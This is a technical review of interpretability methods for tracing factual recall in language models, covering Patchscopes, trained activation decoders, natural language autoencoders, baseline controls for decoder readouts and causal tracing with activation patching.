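A Patchscope of this kind follows one name at a time. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024) extended the method to full sentences in *Unveiling LLMs*. They took 1,000 claims from FEVER, a collection of true and false factual statements, and 400 from CLIMATE-FEVER, a similar collection about climate change. For each claim, they asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to give a verdict and list the facts behind it as logical predicates, such as AuthorOf(Hamlet, William Shakespeare).

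While the model read the claim, the researchers saved the hidden states of its tokens after every layer. They then combined the states from each layer into one vector:

$$\bar{h}^{(\ell)} = \sum_i w_i\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the last token of each noun and verb and 0 for every other token. In "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day", this keeps the last tokens of words such as "Charlemagne", "crowned" and "emperor". When the sum instead included every token of a claim about the cartoon *BoJack Horseman*, the decoded facts were about Homer Simpson and the series *Hannibal* for many layers.

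A second prompt shows three worked examples, about Berlin, *Hamlet* and the Beatles, followed by the placeholder "x". The summed vector replaces the embedding of "x" at the input layer, and the model again writes predicates. Simple rules split each predicate into a subject, a relation and an object. The subject and object become nodes in a knowledge graph, and the relation becomes the link between them. Repeating this for all 32 layers gives a series of graphs, with the layers treated as time steps.

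For the Charlemagne claim, the graph at layer 3 contained basic facts about the words in the sentence, and the graph at layer 9 contained correct facts about Charlemagne. At layer 14 the model confused him with Charles V, a later Holy Roman emperor, but still connected the coronation with Christmas Day and its date. The example below, from the claim "Empress Matilda moved to Germany as a child", shows more of the steps.

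| Layer | What the model wrote about the patched vector |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mexico is a country in North America |
| 2 | No predicates, only an objection that "Mildilda" is not a valid name |
| 4 | Mary Queen of Scots was a queen from Scotland |
| 6 | "Empress Willy" of Germany lived from 970 to 1030 |
| 8 | Empress Matilda of England lived from 1102 to 1167 |
| 10 | She was the daughter of Henry I and the wife of Henry of Anjou |
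| 15 | She was born and died in England |
| 18 | She was born in England, moved to Germany and died in England |
| 20 | Empress Theodora lived in Byzantium |
| 24–32 | No predicates, only a request for an explanation |

Bronzini and colleagues found a similar progression across many claims. In layers 1 to 3, only 40% of the patched runs produced text in the required format. At layer 4, 75% gave valid facts about the subject or something related to it. Layers 5 to 21 produced the richest facts, which tended to shift towards the claim's topic. From layer 27 to 32, more than 90% of the output was unusable, consisting of nonsense, requests for clarification or remarks about the Beatles.

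In the middle layers, the decoded facts sometimes switched between the entities in a claim. For "Robin was murdered by the Joker in a 1989 book", they were about Robin at first, mostly about the Joker and Batman in layers 6 to 17, and then about Robin again. Bronzini and colleagues think that the model fills in its information about one entity before it processes the next. Alternatively, the balance within the summed vector may change, so that the second run picks up a different name.

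The early part of these traces agrees well with the Patchscopes results, since both show the model working out who a name refers to over the first few layers. The facts in the middle layers are harder to interpret. A vector from layer 8 passes through all 32 layers in the second run. If it identifies Matilda, the second run can recall her dates by itself, so their appearance at layer 8 doesn't show that the first run had recalled them by then. Similarly, the second run could have connected Charlemagne's coronation with 25 December, because the sum had already put both parts of the claim into one vector.

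The move to Germany is even weaker evidence of recall, because it is already in the claim. A hidden state that only represents the sentence would be enough to produce the predicate MovedTo(Empress Matilda, Germany), whether or not the model has stored that fact.

Bronzini and colleagues also had no ground truth for what Llama 2 represented at layer 18, so they could only judge by inspection whether the decoded text was relevant to the claim. Comparing the text with history doesn't fill this gap. The text places Matilda's death in England rather than Rouen, but this error could come from the hidden state, from the second run, or from something false that the model learned and the hidden state represents faithfully.

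The model was also bad at the task. It got 58% of the FEVER verdicts right, although calling every claim true would have scored 73%. It did somewhat better on the climate claims, at 71%. So at least for FEVER, a typical trace may come from a model that fails to apply the right facts to the claim.

### Why the text breaks down in the last layers

Bronzini and colleagues tentatively suggest that the late collapse occurs because the model has finished recalling facts, so little factual knowledge remains in the states and attention shifts to the examples in the prompt. They cite attention maps that focus slightly on the example tokens in the final layers. The output began to degrade at layer 24 for the claim about an empress's life, at layer 22 for one about the creator of a television show, and at layer 20 for the one about a comic book. They suggest that recall ends earlier when the topic is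 narrower, but this comparison uses only three claims, which differ in much more than breadth.

A rival explanation is that the experiment inserts late states at the input layer, which normally receives embeddings. A state from layer 30 has a different statistical pattern, as the work on the tuned lens showed, and usually a much larger norm. Bronzini and colleagues also add several such vectors without rescaling the result. Barez and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of Patchscopes, because an ordinary model has not been trained to read inserted states, and unfamiliar ones can distort the output even when they contain the information.

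The remarks about the Beatles must have come from the second run falling back on its own last example. The Beatles appear only in the second prompt, and the single example in the first prompt is about George W. Bush, so a shift of attention in the first run could not have put the Beatles into the saved states. The second run could have fallen back on its example either because the vector contained no facts or because the early layers couldn't use them, and the remarks don't show which.

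The Patchscopes experiments provide some evidence that the states themselves also change. Attribute extraction got worse for late source layers even when the researchers tried every target layer, so a poor fit with the input layer does not fully explain the decline. But placeholder contamination affected the late target layers, which makes this evidence less clear.

The misfit probably explains much of the collapse, so the layer where the text breaks down is weak evidence of where recall ends. Inserting the same states at a later layer, or rescaling them first, would be a fairly easy way to test this.

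In other models too, the format of the output is a poor guide to its content. When Bronzini and colleagues repeated the Robin trace with Falcon 7B, the model continued to write well-formed predicates in many late layers, but they were about the tennis player Rafael Nadal and then about New York.

### Training a decoder

If untrained models are bad at reading inserted states, researchers can train them to do it. Barez and colleagues explain that LatentQA fine-tunes a copy of the model, called the decoder, on hidden states that are each paired with a question and the right answer. In one example, the original model receives an instruction to write with "triumphant hubris". The decoder receives only the resulting hidden state and has to answer a question about how the assistant will write its reply.

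Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a broader mix of about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions given to an assistant, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the decoder to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the saved states. Training for an 8-billion-parameter model took only about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The states came from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. To insert a state $v$ at a placeholder, Karvonen and colleagues add it to the state already there, after an early layer:

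$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The double bars denote the length of a vector. The formula scales $v$ to the length of the state it joins, so a late state doesn't overwhelm the rest of the run just because it is long.

In a test directly relevant to factual recall, they fine-tuned several models on invented biographies of 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food and a country of origin. They then ran a prompt containing only a person's name, saved the hidden states from halfway through the model and asked the decoder for an attribute. The open models' decoders were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without decoder training. Claude Haiku 3.5's decoder was right 35% of the time, but the extra kinds of training data made no clear difference for that model.

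The fine-tuned models gave the right attribute more than 80% of the time when asked directly in open-ended questions, so the decoders missed most of what the models had learned. The attributes may not have formed yet at the name, or the decoders may have been unable to read them. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their decoders often guess wrongly and aren't trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to improve them by using better training conversations and states from several layers and positions at once.

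### Natural language autoencoders

Writing questions and answers for a decoder requires someone to know in advance what a state contains. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that avoids this. One model, the verbaliser $V$, turns a hidden state into an English description. Another, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training rewards both for reducing the error:

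$$\min_{V,\,R}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert h - R\!\left(V(h)\right)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstruction improves. But the reward doesn't require them to be true. A description could score well by repeating the text the model was reading, for instance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that text that identifies a state may still misdescribe what the state represents. The paper also points out that both models first learn from Claude's summaries of the preceding text, which may shape the kind of description they later produce.

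The lack of ground truth is a problem here as well. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* uses the word "implausible" rather than "false" for a description that says, for example, that a recipe is about dogs, because such a description could, in principle, still be right about the computation.

To check descriptions against something closer to a known answer, researchers can fine-tune a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to twelve such models, with no further training. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. For each original model, the prompt was the same whether the secret was "moon", "ship" or "snow", so the word could not have come from the prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*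 (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of the fine-tuned model and had a verbaliser describe the difference. These descriptions revealed the word for most of the models tested.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence of hidden knowledge of a less artificial kind in Qwen3-8B. They asked the model to identify the period of a book, the age of a blogger or the native language of an essay writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text itself. The descriptions still contained many false claims. A short final stage of training, in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, reduced these substantially.

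Longer training did not always help. All the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose sharply over the first 100 training steps. But by step 500, the descriptions revealed less about a book's period and the methods the model used in mathematics, although the reconstructions were still improving.

They trained the autoencoder on states from layer 24, yet for six of the secret words it named the word more reliably when given a state from an early layer. A decoder's accuracy can therefore vary with depth in ways that its training doesn't predict, so a plot of accuracy by layer reflects both where the information is and where the decoder can read it. Bazzani and Mossing got better results on several tests by feeding in layers 8 to 35 together. This is useful for finding out what a model knows, but the resulting description can't be traced to any one layer.

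## Does the decoded text come from the hidden state or from the decoder?

A decoder is itself a language model, so when it outputs "German" for the hidden state at "Merkel", the language may not have come from the state. The decoder may have recognised the name and filled in the language from what it learned in training, or just guessed a common language. In either case, the fact seems to form too early. A decoder can also miss an answer that the state does hold, which makes the fact seem to form too late or not at all.

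### Facts the decoder already knows

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if someone can get it by looking inside a model but not by prompting it. They first tested decoders on six kinds of fact that earlier work had used for this purpose, such as a country's currency and an athlete's sport. On Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA decoder was right 64% of the time on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question, without any hidden states. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model beat both decoders.

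High scores on these facts are therefore weak evidence of what the states contain. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states after layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer using the reconstructed text. With states from every token position, this method did about as well as the LatentQA decoder on most of the tasks. So a decoder could succeed by recovering the prompt and answering it itself, though the test doesn't prove that decoders work this way.

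A test can separate reading from recall only if the target model knows something that the decoder does not. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA for this purpose. It describes 72 invented people with six attributes each. They fine-tuned a target model on 500 biographies and interviews per person but did not train the decoder on them. They then gave the target model the prompt "My name is", followed by a person's name, and asked the decoder for one of that person's attributes. The dataset has three versions, which differ in how easily a person's attributes can be guessed from their name. The scores below are for Llama.

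| Version | Example | Country, LatentQA | Country, Patchscopes | Board game, LatentQA | Board game, Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz: Pakistan, Scrabble | 72% | 17% | 42% | 42% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz: France, Ticket to Ride | 3% | 9% | 1% | 27% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna: Veloria, Lexical Read | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given hidden states from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, the LatentQA decoder output the original, stereotypical country for 94% of the people and the country the model had actually learned for 3%. The decoder evidently identified each person's name and inferred the country from it.

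The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the facts, since it completed direct prompts about them with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. But the decoder would have had to write words like "Veloria" that it had never seen. The states may also have lacked the attributes, because the prompt "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't ask for any of them. In a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten values per attribute, a linear probe on the layer-15 state was right only 18% to 38% of the time, compared with about 10% for blind guessing.

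For their invented biographies, Karvonen and colleagues used the shuffled version, which avoids the problem of unknown words. Their trained open-model decoders outperformed untrained ones on this version, which suggests that trained decoders do get something from the states. The researchers also point out that the fine-tuned models fell to near chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form. The models' knowledge may have been brittle, which would limit any decoder.

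Li and colleagues also reversed the design by teaching the fantasy world to the decoder and giving it hidden states from an ordinary Llama that had never encountered that world. A faithful decoder should have scored zero. The LatentQA decoder scored between 12% and 45%, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of this is luck, given the small number of possible answers, but the higher scores are well above what a single blind guess would achieve.

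When researchers trace ordinary facts, the decoder is usually a copy of the model under study, so any fact it adds from its own weights is also stored in the model. This makes the error easy to overlook, because only the layer the fact is attributed to is wrong.

### How many chances did the decoder get?

Patchscopes' 27% for shuffled board games looks like an exception, since neither the name nor the decoder's own knowledge could supply the answer. But Li and colleagues kept the generous scoring of the original Patchscopes tests, which counts a success if any target layer gives the right answer. For Llama, that means 32 outputs per question. If each output is an independent guess with a chance $p$ of being right, the chance of at least one hit in $n$ outputs is

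$$P(\text{hit}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $n = 32$, a decoder that guesses right only 1% of the time is scored correct on 28% of the questions. At $p = 0.1$, the figure is 97%. The inflation is smaller in practice because real outputs for the same person resemble one another. It is greatest for attributes such as sports and board games, where a few popular answers cover many people.

A direct check was to prompt an ordinary Llama with the question 32 times, using a different random seed each time and no hidden states. It scored 19% on both board games and sports, compared with 27% and 24% for Patchscopes. Both methods scored at or near zero on food and drink. The text-only model may have scored slightly lower because it tends to give long answers and only the first 20 tokens counted. This leaves little of Patchscopes' accuracy to attribute to the hidden states.

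The same effect probably raised the scores on real facts. Patchscopes identified an athlete's sport in 73% of cases when a correct answer in any of the 32 outputs counted, but in only about 20% when it used a single source layer and a single target layer. The choice of source layer also changed, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference.

A loose definition of a match also adds false hits. With Ministral, Patchscopes had a very small non-zero score on the fantasy facts, but Li and colleagues looked at the output and found that the "answer" was part of a longer word.

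### When the decoder overrides the state

A decoder's expectations can also hide information. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used source phrases that give an object an unusual colour, such as "Here is a purple broccoli". They copied the hidden state at "broccoli" into the placeholder of a target prompt, "The color of x is green or purple?", and recorded how often the decoder gave the colour from the phrase. They averaged over both orders of the colours to cancel any preference for the first or second option.

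For objects with a strongly expected colour, the decoder gave the colour stated in the context in 23% to 48% of cases in a two-option test, depending on the model. Random guessing would have given 50%. When the target prompt instead showed a few examples and let the decoder complete the colour freely, the rates were only 5% to 18%. Gong and colleagues also ran the two-option test with objects for which the model had no clear preference. Compared with these objects, strong expectations lowered the rate by 18.84% on average, and by 11.84% to 28.47% for individual models.

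Their correction, called BALOR, estimates the decoder's expectation and subtracts it. It runs the target prompt $T$ with the hidden state inserted, and also a contrast prompt $T^*$ that contains the plain word "broccoli" and no inserted state. It then combines the logits $z$ from the two runs:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z(T) - \alpha\,z(T^*)\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In an invented example, the patched run gives "green" a logit of 3 and "purple" 2.5, so the decoder outputs "green". The contrast run gives them logits of 4 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected logits are 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 for "green" and 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4 for "purple", so the answer becomes "purple". The hidden state made "purple" more likely than the word alone does, but not enough to change the answer without the correction.

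In the two-option colour test, the more stable of BALOR's two versions raised the rate by 12 to 33 percentage points.

| Model | Original Patchscopes | With BALOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 73% |

Prompts that told the decoder to rely only on the context were much less dependable and sometimes made it worse.

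These gains are encouraging but somewhat hard to judge, because every source phrase in the test gave the object its less typical colour. A method that only penalised the typical colour would also score well. Testing phrases such as "Here is a green broccoli" would show whether BALOR also preserves correct answers. With Llama 2, the corrected decoder still performs no better than chance.

The colour in these phrases comes from the prompt, whereas tracing factual recall means looking for something the model has stored. For stored facts, the answer the decoder is biased towards is usually the right one. The same bias that obscures the colour of the purple broccoli would therefore make the decoder more likely to output "German" for Merkel, whether or not the hidden state contains her language.

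### Missing an answer that is there

A decoder can miss much of the information in a hidden state. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, saved the hidden state at the last token of short texts and had several decoders answer questions about each text. On Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes attempted 99% of the questions and scored 0.027 out of 1 for accuracy, while LatentQA scored 0.475 on the same texts. Each decoder used its best layer, so Patchscopes missed a good deal of information that another decoder could recover. A fluent wrong answer from Patchscopes is therefore very weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the information.

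Zhao and colleagues suggest using two separate models. The first turns the hidden state into text without seeing any question, and the second answers from that text alone. This method scored 0.608 with Llama as the decoder. It also lets researchers see whether a detail was missing from the text or was lost when the second model answered. They acknowledge that a detail may still be missing from the text because the first model failed to read it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a state represents from what a trained decoder can put into words.

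The lenses can miss things too. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared what the logit lens can read with what a model can do when its hidden state is slightly altered. The study covered 12 tasks, including naming a country's capital, giving an antonym and forming a plural, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf averaged the hidden states at the last position of prompts that included worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without any. Adding the difference, called a function vector, to the hidden state of a plain prompt should make the model perform the task. This technique is known as steering.

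Nadaf counted steering as successful if the steered model answered more than 10% of the examples correctly. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, it ranked the first token of the right answer in the top ten for more than 10% of the examples. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. The gap was especially large for capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. With a vector added at layer 4, the model gave the right capital up to 88% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt, but the lens found it in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

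Nadaf read the logit lens on plain prompts, without the vector, and on those prompts the model output the right capital only 8% of the time. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own output, so a low score there correctly shows that the model was not about to output the capital. The low score need not mean that the lens missed an answer present throughout the network. In one of the ten cases, the colours of objects in Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the lens's success rate rose from 1% to 92% once Nadaf added the vector, which supports this reading.

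For capitals in Llama, though, the lens still found the answer in at most 7.8% of cases after steering. This may be partly because the two measures count different things. Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens measure counts only the answer's first token at a single position. If the model writes "the city of Paris", steering succeeds, but the lens could easily miss the answer.

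Nadaf also tried stronger decoders. A simplified tuned lens, which can rescale and shift each number in the hidden state but cannot mix them, recovered only one of 14 cases (this part of the study counted slightly more cases). This is a weak test because the original tuned lens uses a full matrix and can correct for rotated coordinates. A small neural network trained to predict the answer from the hidden state recovered five of the original ten. When the answer was the first letter of a word in instruction-tuned Gemma 2, the network had the right letter in its top ten for 91% of new words, compared with 8% for the logit lens.

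Nadaf paired each of these probes with a control, trained on the same hidden states but with the answers shuffled among the inputs. The control can learn which answers are common but not which answer belongs to which input. Nadaf accepted a probe's result only if it beat the control by at least five percentage points. The probes for object colours failed this test in all six models despite scoring 82% to 88%, because their controls scored 88% to 99%. The task has only about eight colours, so almost any list of ten likely words will contain the right one.

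For the same reason, the colour results can't show that the information is absent. Three of the five cases that no decoder could read are about colours, where a top-ten score could hardly have detected the information. The recovered capitals also call for some caution. The probe put the right capital in its top ten for 40% of new countries from layer 2 of Llama, against 12.5% for its twin. But it had seen few of those capitals in training, as with the company chief executives in the Patchscopes comparison, and shared first tokens such as "San" or "Port" may have helped.

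A function vector also encodes a task, not an answer. The same vector works for France and Japan, and when Nadaf sent the vectors to the output head, they mostly produced unrelated fragments of words. When the vector at layer 4 leads to "Paris", the remaining 28 layers can compute the capital from the country in the prompt. So the study gives good evidence that a model can store a fact that the lens doesn't show, but much weaker evidence that the finished answer was already in the hidden state. The Eiffel Tower example from Lincroft and colleagues is more direct evidence of that, because the copied state itself changed the answer to "Paris" while the lens ranked another word first.

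### Controls for a readout

A researcher needs to know what the decoder would output without the hidden state at "Merkel" before concluding that "German" came from that state. The simplest baseline is to run the target prompt without patching its placeholder. A stricter one replaces the placeholder with the name as ordinary text, as BALOR's contrast prompt does. If the decoder produces the correct answer from the text "Merkel" alone, a correct answer from the patched run shows at most that the state identifies her.

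An inserted vector can also disturb the decoder regardless of its content. Inserting a random vector of the same length shows which answers the decoder gives when the input is meaningless. Zhang and Xin (2026) show how to use such controls in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They translated hidden states from a small Pythia model into the format of a larger one and inserted them into the larger model while it answered questions. The transfer looked promising because the translated states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own states, where 1 means the same direction.

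| State inserted into the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8.84% |
| Its own state, put back unchanged | 8.84% |
| Translated state for the same question | 0.25% |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.76% |
| Translated state for a different question | 0.59% |
| Random vector of normal length | 0.00% |

Putting the model's own state back changed nothing, so the insertion procedure did not cause the failure. The right translated state did no better than one from another question, which means no useful information got through. Zhang and Xin also scored whole words instead of fragments, which lowered the result with no insertion from 10.35% to 8.84%.

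A state from another subject is probably the most useful control for tracing facts, because unlike a random vector it is a normal input for the decoder. Let $D(h_s)$ be the decoder's answer for subject $s$, $a_s$ the correct answer, and $s'$ another subject with a different answer. The part of the score that depends on having the right state, averaged over $N$ subjects, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\Big(\mathbf{1}[D(h_s)=a_s]-\mathbf{1}[D(h_{s'})=a_s]\Big)$$

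where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people are native English speakers and a decoder always answers "English". It scores 40% with the right states and 40% with the wrong ones, so the difference is zero. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found a real case of this in their work on secret words. For one model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of hidden states from models with some other secret, which made the decoder look much better at finding "book" than it was.

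This control removes lucky guesses, but it can't detect a decoder that identifies Merkel from the state and supplies her language from its own weights, because such a decoder also needs Merkel's state to answer. Detecting this requires facts that the decoder hasn't learned and can't infer from the name. Shuffled attributes work better than invented words because the decoder can at least write the answers. The researcher should also confirm that the target model has learned the facts. As an alternative, Li and colleagues suggest using real facts from after the decoder's training.

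The choice of layer also needs a control, because picking the layer with the best score can overstate accuracy. Suppose a decoder is right 10% of the time at every one of 32 layers and is tested on 50 facts. If the errors at different layers are independent, the best layer will typically score close to 20%, and a plot will show a false peak. Choosing the layer on one set of facts and reporting its score on another removes this bias. Zhang and Xin fixed their layer before the final run, and Zhao and colleagues chose theirs on separate validation texts. Even so, the best Llama layer for the same texts varied by method. It was 21 for Patchscopes, 27 for LatentQA and 31 for the two-stage method.

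A failed readout also needs a comparison. Before concluding that a layer-10 state lacks "German", a researcher should show that the same decoder can find such an answer in a layer-10 state known to contain one. Such states are hard to find for stored facts, so one substitute is to put the fact in the source prompt, as Gong and colleagues did with colours, and check that the decoder can at least recover it.

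## How does patching show which hidden states cause the answer?

A decoder shows what someone can extract from a hidden state, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing tests this by copying hidden states from a clean run into a corrupted one. It needs no second prompt or trained decoder.

### Three runs of one prompt

A trace of "The Space Needle is in the city of" works as follows.

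1. In the clean run, the model reads the intact prompt, and the researcher saves the hidden state at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model still has the relation but can no longer tell which building it is about.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces one hidden state with the saved clean one. The remaining layers then run as usual.

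The third run has to be repeated for every combination of position and layer, so the nine-token prompt needs 432 restored runs in a model with 48 layers. Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a bell-shaped distribution whose standard deviation was three times that of real embeddings, and they traced each prompt with ten samples of noise.

Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h}$ its probability after restoring the clean hidden state $h$. Then

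$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,h} - P_*, \qquad \mathrm{recovery}(h) = \frac{\mathrm{IE}(h)}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the answer's probability. The indirect effect (IE) is the part of that drop that restoring one state reverses. It is called "indirect" because the subject influences the output through that state. Recovery is 0 if restoring the state does nothing and 1 if it brings back the full clean probability.

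For the Space Needle prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability for "Seattle" of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.46 (an invented number), the indirect effect would be 0.46 − 0.001 = 0.459, and recovery would be 0.459 / 0.922, or about 0.50.

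Averaging each effect over many facts gives the average total effect (ATE) and the average indirect effect (AIE). Average recovery depends on whether one divides the indirect effect by the total effect for each fact and then averages, or divides the AIE by the ATE. If noise lowers an answer's probability only from 0.03 to 0.02, restoring a state that adds 0.01 counts as full recovery. Dividing first gives this fact the same weight as the Space Needle fact, while dividing the AIE by the ATE gives it almost none.

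### Reading the map

Researchers usually plot the indirect effects as a heat map with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Some of the pattern follows from the architecture and would appear for any fact. For example, tokens before the subject have no effect at any layer, because attention carries information only forward and so the noise never reaches them.

At the answer position, the effect must start at zero because the embedding of "of" was never corrupted. After the last layer, it must equal the total effect because the output head uses only that hidden state. A strong effect in the upper layers at this position is therefore unsurprising, as Meng and colleagues point out. The layer where the effect starts to rise is more informative because it indicates roughly when information about the subject arrives.

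The subject's row has to end at zero, because no layers remain to move information from the subject to the answer position. If the subject is a single token, the row also has to start at full recovery, since restoring its embedding removes all the noise. If the subject has several tokens, restoring only the last one's embedding leaves the others corrupted. The effect can then grow over the next few layers, as the clean state comes to include the rest of the name, and fall once attention has copied most of the information to the answer position. A peak in the middle of this row is therefore a real finding, but it could come from combining the tokens of the name as well as from recalling facts about the subject.

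### The original experiment

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, which gives an average total effect (ATE) of 18.6 percentage points. They found an early site at the last subject position, strongest at layer 15 (counting from 0), and a late site at the answer position in the upper layers. Restoring the single hidden state at the early site's peak recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect.

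Restoring only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs separates the effects of the two kinds of sublayer. Restoring one layer's output had a negligible effect, so the outputs of ten neighbouring layers were restored at once.

| Restored | Position | Peak layer | AIE, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject | centred on 17 | 6.6 |
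| Ten attention outputs | Last subject | not given | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Answer | centred on 32 | about 8.0 |

MLPs therefore contribute most at the early site, and attention contributes most at the late one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models, some of which fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right.

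A further test helps distinguish recalling facts about the subject from assembling its name. Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the subject but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such change. An early clean state therefore seems to help restore the answer only through the middle MLPs, while a later one already includes what they add. Meng and colleagues infer that these MLPs recall facts about the subject. They also tested this idea by editing the weights, but that test has its own problems.

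### Noise or another subject

A researcher can use a counterfactual prompt for the corrupted run instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens. In one pair, the prompts are about which sport Honus Wagner (baseball) and Don Shula (football) played professionally. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject position of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With the counterfactual prompt, the peak was barely noticeable, so that curve alone would give little reason to single out layer 16. Across different window sizes, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with counterfactual prompts.

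Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact, because such embeddings never occurred in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) copy the name, and on intact prompts they gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads attended just as clearly to "John". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct this attention brought back the whole effect after the swap, but only about half of it after noise.

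The two corruptions also remove different information, which could explain part of the gap. Patching between Wagner and Shula can't reveal a layer where the model only recognises the subject as a sportsman, because both men are sportsmen. Noise removes that information too, so restoring it counts towards the noise curve. In this case both curves are correct, but the noise curve shows where the model recovers everything about Wagner, while the other shows where it recovers what distinguishes him from Shula.

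Counterfactual prompts sometimes give a sharper curve than noise. In addition and subtraction problems with GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda found that patching effects were up to four times more concentrated with counterfactual prompts than with noise. They recommend counterfactual prompts where possible, and noise where no subject of matching length is available.

The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues got similar traces when they also corrupted the token after the subject, or matched the noise to the distribution of real embeddings. But when the noise was only as wide as the normal spread of embeddings, the total effect was too small to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than in the original experiment, the model can sometimes still answer correctly.

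Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a corruption can hurt performance: by deleting information about the subject, or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Noise may do both, for example by making the Space Needle's embedding resemble another subject's, or nothing the model knows. To reduce spoofing, they replace the subject's embeddings with a single vector used for all prompts. They train this vector so that the restored run comes as close as possible to the clean probability.

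With this method, the attention outputs of GPT-2 XL at the answer position stood out much more clearly than with noise. Restoring them in layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on the middle layers, 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7%, so the late site looks narrower.

The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson train a separate constant for each component they test, and the training favours high recovery. But they trained the constants for the middle layers in the same way, and those layers still recovered almost nothing. Li and Janson also evaluated the constants on prompts they had not used for training. So the narrower site is fairly good evidence that some of the spread in the noise-based curve comes from the noise.

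### Restoring or damaging

Causal tracing copies a clean state into a corrupted run to test whether that state is sufficient to bring the answer back while the rest of the subject stays corrupted. A researcher can also do the reverse, copying a corrupted state into a clean run. If the answer disappears even though everything else is intact, the clean state was necessary.

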